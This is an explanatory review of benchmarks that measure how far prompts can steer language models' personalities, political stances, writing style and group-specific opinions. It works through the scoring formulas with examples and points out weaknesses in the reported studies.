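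Some curves fall as statements are added, most noticeably for Phi-3-medium, possibly because the prompts resemble many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model copies them. Training a model to resist this attack may also make it resist a long list of steering statements. The researchers suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

### Newer models and the problem of the starting point

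Dong and colleagues ran the benchmark on five open models and reported the sum of the two indices. With one statement, the sums ranged from 0.60 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.82 for Olmo-3.1-32B, the newest of the five. With five statements, all five models scored between 0.85 and 0.93, so close to the maximum of 1 that the benchmark can hardly distinguish between them.

Adding the indices cancels out the default. In the worked example, the sum is 0.35, which is the distance between the two steered positions, 0.85 and 0.50. The sum therefore measures the range that prompting can cover, regardless of the model's default position.

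This helps explain an apparent contradiction between the two studies. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B with one statement. For personality traits, Miehling and colleagues report 0.23 up and 0.56 down, while Dong and colleagues report 0.43 up and 0.38 down. The sums are almost the same, at 0.79 and 0.81, but the easier direction is down in the first study and up in the second.

The most likely explanation is that the two teams measured from different starting points. Miehling and colleagues' figures put the model's average default across all traits at about 0.71, so its average upward index could not exceed 0.29. Dong and colleagues report 0.45, and their scores in each direction level off at around 0.5 for every model, as one would expect if they measured from the middle of the scale. Moving up 0.24 from 0.71 and moving up 0.45 from 0.50 both end at about 0.95, so the model probably behaved in much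 the same way in both studies.

Another reason for caution about small differences in these scores is that Dong and colleagues report a sum of 0.60 for Qwen-2.5-7B with one statement in their main results but 0.77 in their breakdown by type of trait.

The original method also needs the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which some commercial providers don't reveal. Miehling and colleagues tried reading the written answers instead, but many models stopped using the required format once the prompt contained steering statements.

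In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in May 2026, using written answers from seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model answered 70 political questions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", once with no persona and once with each of 12 personas. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times. The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, authoritarian and libertarian) at three intensities. Each persona was a paragraph in the system prompt that assigned the model a set of beliefs.

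All seven models moved far from their defaults. On scales from 0 to 100, the average distance ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 to 33 for Kimi K2, although the uncertainty ranges of models with similar scores overlapped. The researchers also gave DeepSeek a neutral persona about as long as the most extreme ones. It moved the model 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the extreme personas. The prompt's content therefore caused most of the movement, which a comparison with the default alone can't establish.

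The economic results repeat the pattern in the worked example. The most extreme right-wing persona moved the models 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. But the left-wing persona brought them closer to its target, 8 points from the extreme compared with 11 for the right-wing persona. Six of the seven models started on the left, so the right-wing target was further away. An auditor who reported only the distance moved would conclude that the models were easier to steer right than left.

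The starting point does not fully explain the asymmetry, although Bućan and colleagues argue that off-centre defaults account for it in general. In their results, the average default on the scale from authority to liberty was about 56, close to the centre. The most extreme authoritarian persona moved the models about 50 points, nearly 90% of the available room, and the libertarian one moved them 29 points, about two-thirds of the room. The authoritarian persona therefore had more effect even relative to the room available. That could reflect something about the models, or the authoritarian paragraph may have been more forceful. Two prompts of equal length and similar style can differ in force, and so can two lists with the same number of statements.

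Stronger prompts sometimes had less effect here too. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers when prompted with the most extreme left-wing persona than with the intermediate one. Safety training may limit how far left the models go, but the questionnaire could also be the cause. A revolutionary might reject a proposal to raise taxes on the rich as too timid, so a model that played the revolutionary well would score as less left-wing.

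Whether movement is good depends on what the researchers are looking for. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often different prompting techniques changed the positions of nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 issues. A Mistral model changed its position on 19 of them, which the paper treats as a sign that its views are weakly held and that it is easier to manipulate. Grok-3-mini was the most persistent, and rewording the question was the most effective way to change its answers. A change counts toward steerability only if it goes in a direction that someone requested. People who reword a question aren't requesting a different opinion, so this kind of change is a fault even in a model that should be steerable.

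### Changes that the index misses

Each statement in the benchmark is labeled for only one trait, so Miehling and colleagues can't measure how traits change together. For example, Llama-3-8B by default leaned both politically liberal (0.99) and politically conservative (0.58). A prompt that made it more conservative might have made it less liberal or left it agreeing with both sides, and the conservative index would be the same in either case.

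Bućan and colleagues could see some joint changes because they scored every answer on four scales. In a follow-up test, they used personas that specified only economic views and views on government. The models' scores on a third scale, from tradition to progress, still varied by 32 to 62 points between personas, compared with 50 to 83 on the economic scale. The right-wing authoritarian persona moved all seven models into the traditional half. A user who wanted only what the persona described might object to that, but some of the change may come from questions that touch on both subjects. (Whether models can adopt less common combinations of views is a separate test.)

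Another weakness is that forced answers can create a default the model wouldn't show in conversation. When asked openly whether it often starts arguments, unsteered Llama-3-8B replied that it was a digital assistant and didn't argue with people. When it had to answer yes or no, this kind of detachment produced an agreeableness score of 0.98. Bućan and colleagues let models choose "neutral", and by default Qwen3.6 Max Preview did so 82% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6%. A score near the centre can therefore mean either moderate views or a reluctance to answer, and a reluctant model will seem to move a long way once a persona gets it to take a position.

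Miehling and colleagues also looked at a few open-ended answers. After a single statement about ignoring other people's needs, Llama-3-8B wrote that it loved "to stir the pot". With two statements in the prompt, it described upsetting people as a kind of game. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also rated the answers as more extreme when the prompt contained more statements. This is some evidence that the index reflects real behaviour, but it covers only one trait in one model, and the answers read like caricatures. A model can get a high index by producing a caricature, and the researchers say they haven't studied this.

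The reserved questions don't rule out a shallow response either. For example, one prompt tells the model that thorough work is important, and the model is then asked whether it would say it takes "a haphazard approach to tasks". It can answer correctly by noticing that the two statements conflict, without becoming any more careful in its work. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tried to measure how deeply models adopt a persona, and found that a two-sentence system prompt worked at least as well as fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. One commenter doubted this, citing earlier work in which prompted personas did much worse than trained ones when users tried to break them.

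Miehling et al. and Bućan et al. both put the steering text in a fixed system prompt, and neither follows a conversation over several turns. Their scores therefore don't show whether a model will still follow the profile after 20 messages, or whether a user could produce the same change just by talking to it.

Finally, the index does not penalize a model for moving further than the user asked. Suppose a user wants answers slightly more traditional than the default, at 0.75 instead of 0.70. A model that moves to exactly 0.75 gets an index of 0.05, and a model that overshoots to 0.95 gets 0.25.

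## Measuring how close a text comes to what was asked

The text-rewriting test by Chang and colleagues counts overshooting as an error. They released it in May 2025, after a 2024 workshop paper, *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, and published the final version in March 2026.

### Turning a text into four numbers

The test treats a text as a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute. Chang and colleagues chose four attributes that a fixed formula or a simple count can measure:

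- Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs to follow the text.
- Formality is the Heylighen–Dewaele score, which depends on parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise it, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. The reasoning is that informal language relies more on context. "She put it there" makes sense only to someone who knows who, what and where.
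- Lexical diversity is a measure known as MTLD. A program reads through the text and tracks what share of the words so far are different from each other. Whenever the share drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, it starts a new chunk. The score is the average length of the chunks, so a text that keeps introducing new words scores higher.
- Length is the number of words.

The Flesch–Kincaid formula uses only the length of sentences and words:

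$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \cdot \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \cdot \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word has a grade of 6.8. If the average word grows to 1.6 syllables, the grade rises to 9.1.

The four scores have very different units, so Chang and colleagues put them all on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot summaries, then stretched the middle 95% of scores for each attribute to fill the scale. Scores outside that range count as 0 or 1.

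| Attribute | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (US grade) | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length (words) | 78 | 1,509 |

A difference of 0.1 is therefore about one school grade or 143 words, and the test counts those as equally large errors. With a different collection of texts, one grade would have been equivalent to a different number of words.

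### Steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality

Let $z_0$ be the source text's position, $z^*$ the position the user wants and $\hat{z}$ the position of the model's output. The error is the gap $e = z^* - \hat{z}$. Chang and colleagues split it into a part that lies along the requested change, $e_{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, $e_{\perp}$. They then calculate three scores, all of which are best at zero:

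$$\text{steering error} = \lVert e \rVert \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

The double bars mean length, so $\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert$ is the size of the change the user asked for and $\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert$ is the size of the change the model made.

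In an example with two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, the source text is at (0.4, 0.4). The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.7, 0.4), which means raising the reading level from grade 6.8 to grade 9.9. The model's version is at (0.6, 0.6).

- The output is 0.1 too low in reading difficulty and 0.2 too high in formality, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.224$.
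- The user asked for an increase of 0.3 in reading difficulty and the model fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is $0.1 / 0.3 = 0.333$.
- Formality changed by 0.2 and the text moved $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.283$ in total, so orthogonality is $0.2 / 0.283 = 0.707$.

A test with a single accuracy score might only check whether the text became harder to read, and this output would pass. Steering error alone would show that something went wrong, but many different outputs have the same steering error:

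| Output | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.476, 0.400) | 0.224 | 0.745 | 0 | Much too small a change |
| (0.600, 0.600) | 0.224 | 0.333 | 0.707 | Too small a change, and more formal |
| (0.700, 0.624) | 0.224 | 0 | 0.598 | Right difficulty, but more formal |

A user who got the top text could ask the model to go further, but the same request would make the bottom text worse.

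Chang and colleagues describe orthogonality as the proportion of movement at right angles to the request, but the score is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes. A score of 0.707 corresponds to 45 degrees, which means that the text moved equally far in the wanted and unwanted directions, not that 71% of the change was unwanted. The score also doesn't measure the size of the unwanted change. If the model in the example had overshot to (1.0, 0.6), its orthogonality would have fallen to 0.316, even though formality would have increased by the same amount. A rewrite that changed only formality, and by a barely measurable amount, would score 1, the worst possible.

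When a user asks for several changes at once, orthogonality also reflects uneven progress among them. Suppose the user asks for equal increases in difficulty, formality and length, and the model increases only difficulty. Its orthogonality is 0.816, even though it changed nothing the user didn't mention and so had no side effects in the ordinary sense.

### What the original test found

The main test has 64 source texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests. For each goal, Chang and colleagues picked three of the four attributes at random and set a target for each between 0.1 and 0.7 above or below the source. The fourth was supposed to stay the same. They chose source texts that cover the range of each attribute evenly, and drew the goals evenly too, because real chat logs contain many requests to make text more formal and longer but few to make it more formal and shorter. A test built from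 such logs would reveal little about the rarer combination.

A template turned each goal into a prompt, such as a request to make a text longer and more formal, with less diverse language. When comparing models, the researchers also told the models to change nothing else, even if the result sounded unnatural. An LLM judge looked for refusals and for rewrites unrelated to the source, and the researchers reviewed what it flagged and had to discard very few responses.

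The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, the lowest of any model on a single attempt. Choosing a random level for each attribute would give 0.770. Returning every text unchanged is a harder baseline to beat. Its error equals the size of the requested change, which should average roughly 0.65 given how the researchers drew their goals, so the best models removed only about a third of that error.

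Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B. Orthogonality hardly improved with size, and the best score was 0.718, for Llama-3.3-70B. A typical rewrite therefore moved slightly further in unwanted directions than in the wanted one. Results were similar for the other model families, including Qwen3, versions of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini. All of these models are now at least a year and a half old.

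Chang and colleagues conclude that side effects are the main obstacle to steerability. The orthogonality scores alone aren't enough to establish this. Every request in the main test involved three changes, so some of the score must come from uneven progress among them. In a simpler test with two attributes and one requested change, Llama-3.1-8B's average orthogonality was only 0.147, partly because it copied some texts word for word.

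The better evidence for side effects comes from plotting how texts changed when the prompt mentioned reading difficulty but not formality. Llama-3.3-70B's rewrites drifted from easy and informal toward hard and formal, so the change in formality was a side effect.

### Formal but easy to read

This link between attributes matters most when a user wants them to move in opposite directions. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when reading difficulty and formality had to rise or fall together, and 0.535 when one had to rise and the other fall. GPT-4.1, a DeepSeek model and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern.

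One request was to make a Reddit post about a farewell party more formal and easier to read. Where the post has "i know x from high school", Llama-3.1-8B wrote "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". The formality score rose from 41 to 64, as requested, but the reading grade also rose, from 6.0 to 13.2. Nearly all of that increase came from word length, which rose from an average of 1.1 syllables to 1.7.

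The two goals don't really conflict, at least as the formulas define them. "The events of last night occurred after midnight" is formal because it has several nouns and no pronouns, but it is still easy to read. It comes from a rewrite by a version of the same model that the researchers fine-tuned on the task. The rewrite raised formality to 54 and slightly lowered the reading grade, mainly by using shorter sentences.

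Formal writing tends to be harder to read, and Chang and colleagues suspect that models have learned this link. To find out whether it comes from the model or from the source texts, they took the many rewrites they had collected from Llama-3.1-8B, removed the changes that the source text and the instructions could explain, and examined how the remaining changes in different attributes were related. Several of these relationships were the reverse of those in the source texts, which suggests that the model was adding patterns of its own. This small analysis of one model doesn't show where the patterns came from, since the 64 source texts are not the model's training data.

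The gap between 0.404 and 0.535 is a reason to include unusual combinations of changes in a steerability test. If most requests ask for changes that usually go together, a model can look more steerable than it is.

### How much of the error comes from words like "slightly"?

The prompts described the size of each change in words rather than numbers. They used "slightly" for a change of less than 0.2, "much" for a change of more than 0.5, and no modifier for changes in between. A model could therefore interpret a request correctly and still miss the numerical target, because the prompt didn't include it.

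Chang and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the requested and actual changes into the same three sizes before scoring them. If the prompt says "slightly more formal", any increase below 0.2 counts as correct. They accept that some miscalibration will remain, because a model may place the boundary between "slightly" and "much" at a different point than they did.

The remaining problem is probably larger than that for length, because their scale is absolute, while people usually use words like "longer" relative to the text they have. On this scale, "longer" with no modifier means adding between 286 and 716 words. A model asked to make a 200-word text longer would have to write about 490 to 920 words. If it doubled the text, it would be marked down for changing it too little, although most users would be satisfied. For a 1,200-word text, however, adding 286 words is a reasonable reading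 of "longer".

This also affects orthogonality. If a model meets the target for formality but adds too few words, the imbalance counts as movement in the wrong direction. There is also no size category for "about the same", so even a tiny change to an attribute the user didn't mention may count as a slight one. But vague wording doesn't explain why formality rises when the prompt doesn't mention it, and prompts that used a scale from 1 to 10 gave only slightly better results.

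Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of time that a team spends on innovation, using ten adverbs from "slightly" to "drastically". With no other information, the model typically chose 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", and 45% for "moderately". When the prompt gave the current share as 75%, all ten adverbs typically produced 80%. The model followed exact numbers perfectly. Such adverbs therefore carry less information than users might think, at least for this model and a task in which it only has to pick a number.

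Exact numbers help much less when the target is a property of a text. In *RephQA* (2025), a test of answers to public health questions, researchers told models to write at Flesch–Kincaid grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. The models generally wrote harder text for higher grades but fell short of the targets, and the gap was larger at the higher grades.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked models for passages at five difficulty levels, each defined as a range of school grades. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-flash each hit the requested range 31.6% of the time, and Grok-4.1-fast did so 21.1% of the time. The requests were spread almost evenly over the five levels, so a model that wrote at the same level whatever was requested would have scored about 20%. The ranges were achievable, since a system that measured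 each draft and had the model edit it succeeded at least 92.5% of the time.

These results may mostly reflect that a model has no built-in way to count syllables per word as it writes. A person told to write at exactly grade 9 would struggle too. Missing the grade level set by a formula is a problem for a publisher with a fixed reading level, but it is weaker evidence that the model misunderstands a user who asks for something "a bit simpler".

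### Attributes that a formula can't measure

Chang and colleagues chose formulas because anyone can check them and they always give the same result for the same text. If an LLM judge had scored the texts instead, a high steering error could have been the judge's mistake. The researchers call their choice of measures "illustrative, not normative" and say that other validated measures could replace them without changing the definitions of the three scores.

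As a check, Llama-3.1-8B compared each rewrite with its source. Its verdicts gave the formulas modest support, agreeing with them 84% of the time on length, 73% on reading difficulty and on formality, and 67% on lexical diversity. The formula for length is just a word count, so disagreement there must come from the judge or from the wording of the question (which text was "more verbose"). On the other attributes, it isn't clear whether the judge or the formula was wrong.

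The formulas can be wrong in obvious ways. "The will is void if the heir dies first" gets a very low reading grade, although many adults would need it explained. "Kids" and "offspring" are both nouns, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the formality score. Zhou and colleagues say that meeting a readability target doesn't show that people will find a text as easy or hard as intended.

None of the four attributes measures values or warmth. For example, "A mother's place is at home" and "A mother's place is at work" get identical scores on all four. For the user who wanted a short, warm answer that respects tradition, this test could check only whether the answer was short.

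Researchers who want to measure more qualities of a text have to rely on trained scorers or LLM judges. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked small open models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1, and measured the result with a neural network trained to recognize formality. With a single request, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. In another experiment, the researchers told the models after each story what formality they had requested and what the scorer had measured, and the models often overshot. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model given five examples in the first prompt had a median error of 0.09 after five rounds. Some of these errors could be the scorer's, the problem Chang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

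Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test qualities closer to warmth in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. They told eight models to be friendly, caring, professional or one of ten other qualities, kept the replies about as long as neutral ones, and had an LLM judge choose which reply showed more of each quality. In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made at least six of the eight models seem less professional. For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge found the friendly reply more professional than the neutral one only 37.6% of the time. Across all pairs of qualities, asking for one moved the win rate for the other an average of 16.6 percentage points away from 50%.

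These figures don't directly measure side effects. A friendly reply that also seems more caring is probably what the user wanted, and a model that expresses more tradition can be expected to become less adventurous. Cho and colleagues therefore count a change as a side effect only if it goes against what the similarity of the two words would predict. "Friendly" and "professional" are fairly similar by their measure, so if a friendlier reply is less professional, that counts as a side effect. The rule is consistent, but it defines side effects using a model of word meanings rather than users' judgments. The judge may also associate a friendly tone with a lack of professionalism, whatever the reply says.

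### Signs of side effects in newer models

None of the 2026 studies repeats the original test on newer models, but one uses the same measure of lexical diversity. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning, the models raised lexical diversity by an average of 53% and cut contractions by 31%. They also used longer words and sentences, which would raise the Flesch–Kincaid grade. Asking them just to "rewrite" a story changed its style by about as much.

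A request to improve a story invites some changes of style, so not all of the changes are side effects. But when the prompt told the models to preserve the author's voice, lexical diversity still went up by 35%. van Nuenen found that this instruction reduced the changes by about a third overall. It was better at stopping the models from adding things, such as emotional words, than from removing the author's "I" and "my". Under the "improve" prompt, GPT-5.4's changes were less than half as large as those of the other two models, so a general statement about current models' behavior would be misleading.

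*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could make answers to research questions more or less complex in steps. Length changed in the right direction 77% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the step. Jargon was far less predictable. GPT-5.1 changed it in the right direction 93% of the time on one step and 25% on another. Flesch readability scores also changed inconsistently. A user who asks one of these models for a simpler explanation will very likely get a shorter one, but it may contain just as many technical terms.

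## Testing models on the views and norms of groups

To test whether a model answers as a vegan or a Republican would, researchers need evidence of what the group thinks, because no formula can check this. They usually take the evidence from surveys or from what members write online. They name or describe the group in the prompt, ask a multiple-choice question and compare the model's choice with the group's.

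With survey data, the right answer is usually the group's most common answer. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) uses this rule only if more than 30 members of the group answered the question, because a handful of people could produce almost any result. It also requires that the groups being compared don't all have the same most common answer, since a question on which Democrats and Republicans mostly agree can't show whether a model can tell them apart.

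### STEER-BENCH

Chen and colleagues built their STEER-BENCH test, released in May 2025, from Reddit discussions. They chose 30 pairs of communities that approach a subject differently, such as r/Parenting and r/childfree or r/keto and r/vegan, and collected posts and comments from 2024. They found 347 topics that both communities in a pair discussed.

For each topic, GPT-4o wrote questions and answers based on comments from both communities, labelled only "r/A" and "r/B" so that it would rely on the comments instead of prior knowledge of the communities. It wrote multiple-choice questions with four options and picked the option that members of each community would choose. It also wrote short open-ended questions with an answer from each community, which serve as examples in the test prompts. The benchmark has about 5,500 multiple-choice questions, but this total includes each question twice,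 once per community, so only about 2,800 are different.

One question, for r/Feminism and r/MensRights, comes from a debate about whether it is safer to meet a bear or a man in a forest. The question is "What comparison is often made between bears and men in this discussion?" The task is to pick the option that a member of r/Feminism would choose. Two of the options are "danger level" and "sexual violence", and someone who had followed the debate could defend either. The question is also about what people say in a discussion, so it tests knowledge of the community more than its values.

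Four volunteers who knew Reddit well checked a sample, skipping unfamiliar communities. The Cohen's kappa between their pooled answers and GPT-4o's was 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This seems to be the source of the 81% accuracy for human experts in the paper's headline comparison, which gives the best models about 65%. The two figures aren't comparable because the volunteers chose between two options and the models among four, so guessing would score 50% for a person and 25% for a model. Kappa is also different from accuracy. If both options were equally common, a kappa of 0.815 would mean that the volunteers and GPT-4o agreed about 91% of the time.

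The table shows how often each model chose GPT-4o's answer when the prompt gave no information about the community, when it gave only the community's name, and when it gave the name and 12 example answers on the same topic. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | No information | Name | Name and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.9% | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.2% | 58.7% | 64.5% |
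| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.7% | 59.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.9% | 56.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.7% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3% | 62.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% | 52.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% | 47.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 51.1% | 55.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.9% | 56.3% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.1% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
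| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6% | 31.4% | 31.1% |

The change from the first column is better evidence of steerability than the final score, and the largest gain is about 11 points. The first column also shows a weakness in the questions. A model that isn't told which community it is answering for has no basis for treating the two copies of a question differently, so it would average at most 50% if the communities' answers always differed. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.9%, so GPT-4o must have given the same answer for both communities on at least about a tenth of the questions. Those questions can't distinguish a steered model from an unsteered one.

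Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most from being given a community's name alone, and did slightly worse when it was also given examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that Claude models may have learned more about these communities in training. They attribute DeepSeek-V3's low scores to training data that was mostly not in English. A fault in the prompts or in how its answers were read seems more likely, because it did far worse than a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model even with no community to imitate.

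Some of the detailed results are unreliable. For examples without the community's name, the paper gives Mistral-7B an overall score of 64.2% but no more than 63.0% in any of the 19 subject areas, which is impossible. The widest gap between models, 53 points on abortion, is based on 32 answers. The benchmark is also meant to cover a community's norms and way of speaking, but models answer with a single letter, so a high score doesn't show that a model could write a post that members would accept as written by a member.

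### Personas whose traits rarely occur together

A model that has learned what liberals usually think may do poorly at portraying a liberal who disagrees. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested this with personas that each combine a group with an opinion from Pew surveys. The groups were liberals, conservatives, women, men, and Black and white Americans. They call a persona incongruous if people in the group are less likely to hold the opinion, as with a liberal who supports more military spending.

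Seven models wrote 50 statements for each persona. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt or its opposite. The steerability score is the percentage that supported the opinion in the prompt. On a sample of 1,200 statements, GPT-4's choices closely matched those of human raters.

| Subject of the opinion | Opinion only | With a group more likely to hold it | With a group less likely to hold it |
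|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average drop from the third column to the fourth is 9.7 percentage points. The second column helps explain this, since it shows the models could argue for the opinions. With no group in the prompt, they expressed the opinions about as well as they did for a matching group. When the prompt included a group that didn't fit the opinion, the models shifted toward that group's usual view, even though the prompt stated the opinion outright.

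GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most steerable of the seven models, scored at least 98% on race and gender whether or not the requested view fitted the group. On politics, its score fell from 100% when the view fitted to 83.5% when it did not. Its statements for any one persona were also much more alike than the other models' were, so it seems to have portrayed each persona in only a few ways.

All seven models are now obsolete, and the newer evidence is limited. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (November 2026), Chu, Pong and colleagues tested how well three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could predict the survey answers of people whose views didn't always fit their backgrounds. The models were right 27% to 29% of the time with an ordinary prompt, and 38% to 41% of the time with a method that trains extra components to preserve the persona. On political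 questions, all three scored exactly 13.8% with the ordinary prompt, which suggests that each gave the same answers regardless of the persona. These averages combine typical and unusual views, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the unusual ones.

Refusals are another problem. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that a role-play model called HER-32B refused some personas as contradictory. Neither this result nor the one from Chu and colleagues is good evidence about the largest current models. The drop may be smaller in those models, since GPT-3.5 Turbo already handled most unusual combinations in 2024. But GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a narrow range of statements, which is a reason to check variety as well as the score.

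### Reading a reward model's opinions from its scores

A reward model doesn't answer survey questions, but it can score each possible answer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models a question together with one answer option at a time, then converted the scores into percentages:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here $r(q,c)$ is the score for option $c$ as an answer to question $q$, and the sum covers all the options. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle compared these percentages with how people in 60 demographic groups had answered the same questions.

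The percentages depend on the scale of the scores as well as their order. If a second reward model gave scores of 4, 2 and 0, it would rank the options identically, but the first option's share would be 87%. This may be one reason the choice of reward model affected the results more than the choice of group did. On one dataset, the reward models' match with all respondents taken together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

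Elle therefore puts more weight on which groups each reward model matched better than others, and these were largely the same across the seven models. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and also matched people earning under $30,000 a year relatively well. They were furthest from some religious groups and from people at the political extremes.

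Prompting did little to steer reward models toward a group's views. Elle added a description of the group in the same three forms that Santurkar and colleagues had tried on language models. The effects were statistically significant but very small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most of the reward models matched a group better without the description. On a separate test of stereotypes, the descriptions made two of five reward models more likely to prefer the stereotyped text.

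The survey format is one reason not to conclude that reward models in general ignore groups. A survey question with a list of options looks little like the conversations that reward models learn from. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models scored between 42% and 59% on a set of moral comparisons, and between 69% and 79% when given an instruction that suited the task. Elle found that the format didn't change the ranking of answers, but tested this on only one survey question.

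The other reason is age, because Elle ran the experiments in 2024. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on responses written for prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. It scored each response under both prompts. On average, a response earned a bonus under the prompt it was written for, of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This reward model therefore does favour answers tailored to a group. The paper treats that as a bias, and it is one if a user only mentioned her gender in passing. If she had asked for advice suited to women, the same preference might be what she wanted. (Whether reward models follow a full profile of one person is a separate question.)

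### The most common answer and the spread of answers

Elle compared whole distributions of answers, while STEER-BENCH has one correct answer per community. The choice matters whenever a group is divided. Suppose 60% of a group thinks that adult children should care for their parents at home, and 40% disagrees. Here is how three models would do if they answered the question many times as members of that group:

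| How often the model says "yes" | Agreement with the most common answer | Distance from the group's spread | Chance of matching a random member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 0 | 52% |
| Half the time | 50% | 0.10 | 50% |

The distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the group's share for each answer. The first model predicts individuals best, but a simulated town built from it would have no dissenters. The second reproduces the group exactly, which is the goal of distributional pluralism, but it would score only 60% on a test of whether it gives the group's most common answer. The third flips a coin and uses no information about the group, but its distance from the group's spread is small because the group is fairly evenly split.

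Something like the coin-flip problem occurs in practice. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked OLMo-3.1-32B for the percentage of people who would choose each answer to World Values Survey questions, without naming a country. Of the 66 countries and regions they compared with the model's percentages, Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and so were the model's percentages. The same effect could explain some of Elle's results. People at the political extremes probably agree with each other more than members of most groups do, so a reward model with fairly even scores would match them badly, whichever answers it scored highest.

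How researchers obtain a model's distribution also matters. They can ask it to state percentages, or look at the probability it gives each answer when it has to choose one. Liu, Kaneko and Chu did both in October 2026, telling three open models to answer for a particular country. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to choose. For example, a model might say that 60% of the group favours home care but, when asked to answer as a member, oppose it nearly every time.

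The two distributions also differ in shape. In a larger comparison of six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, human answers averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 (everything on one answer) to 1 (an even spread). The models' stated percentages were too even, averaging 0.85, and their answer probabilities were far too concentrated, averaging 0.32.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose a weighted average of the two. Across the six models, its top answer matched the model's own choice 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone, but the average distance from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. OLMo's match with Mongolia fell from second place to tenth. The weighted average is a more accurate summary of a model than the stated percentages, but it doesn't change the answers users see.

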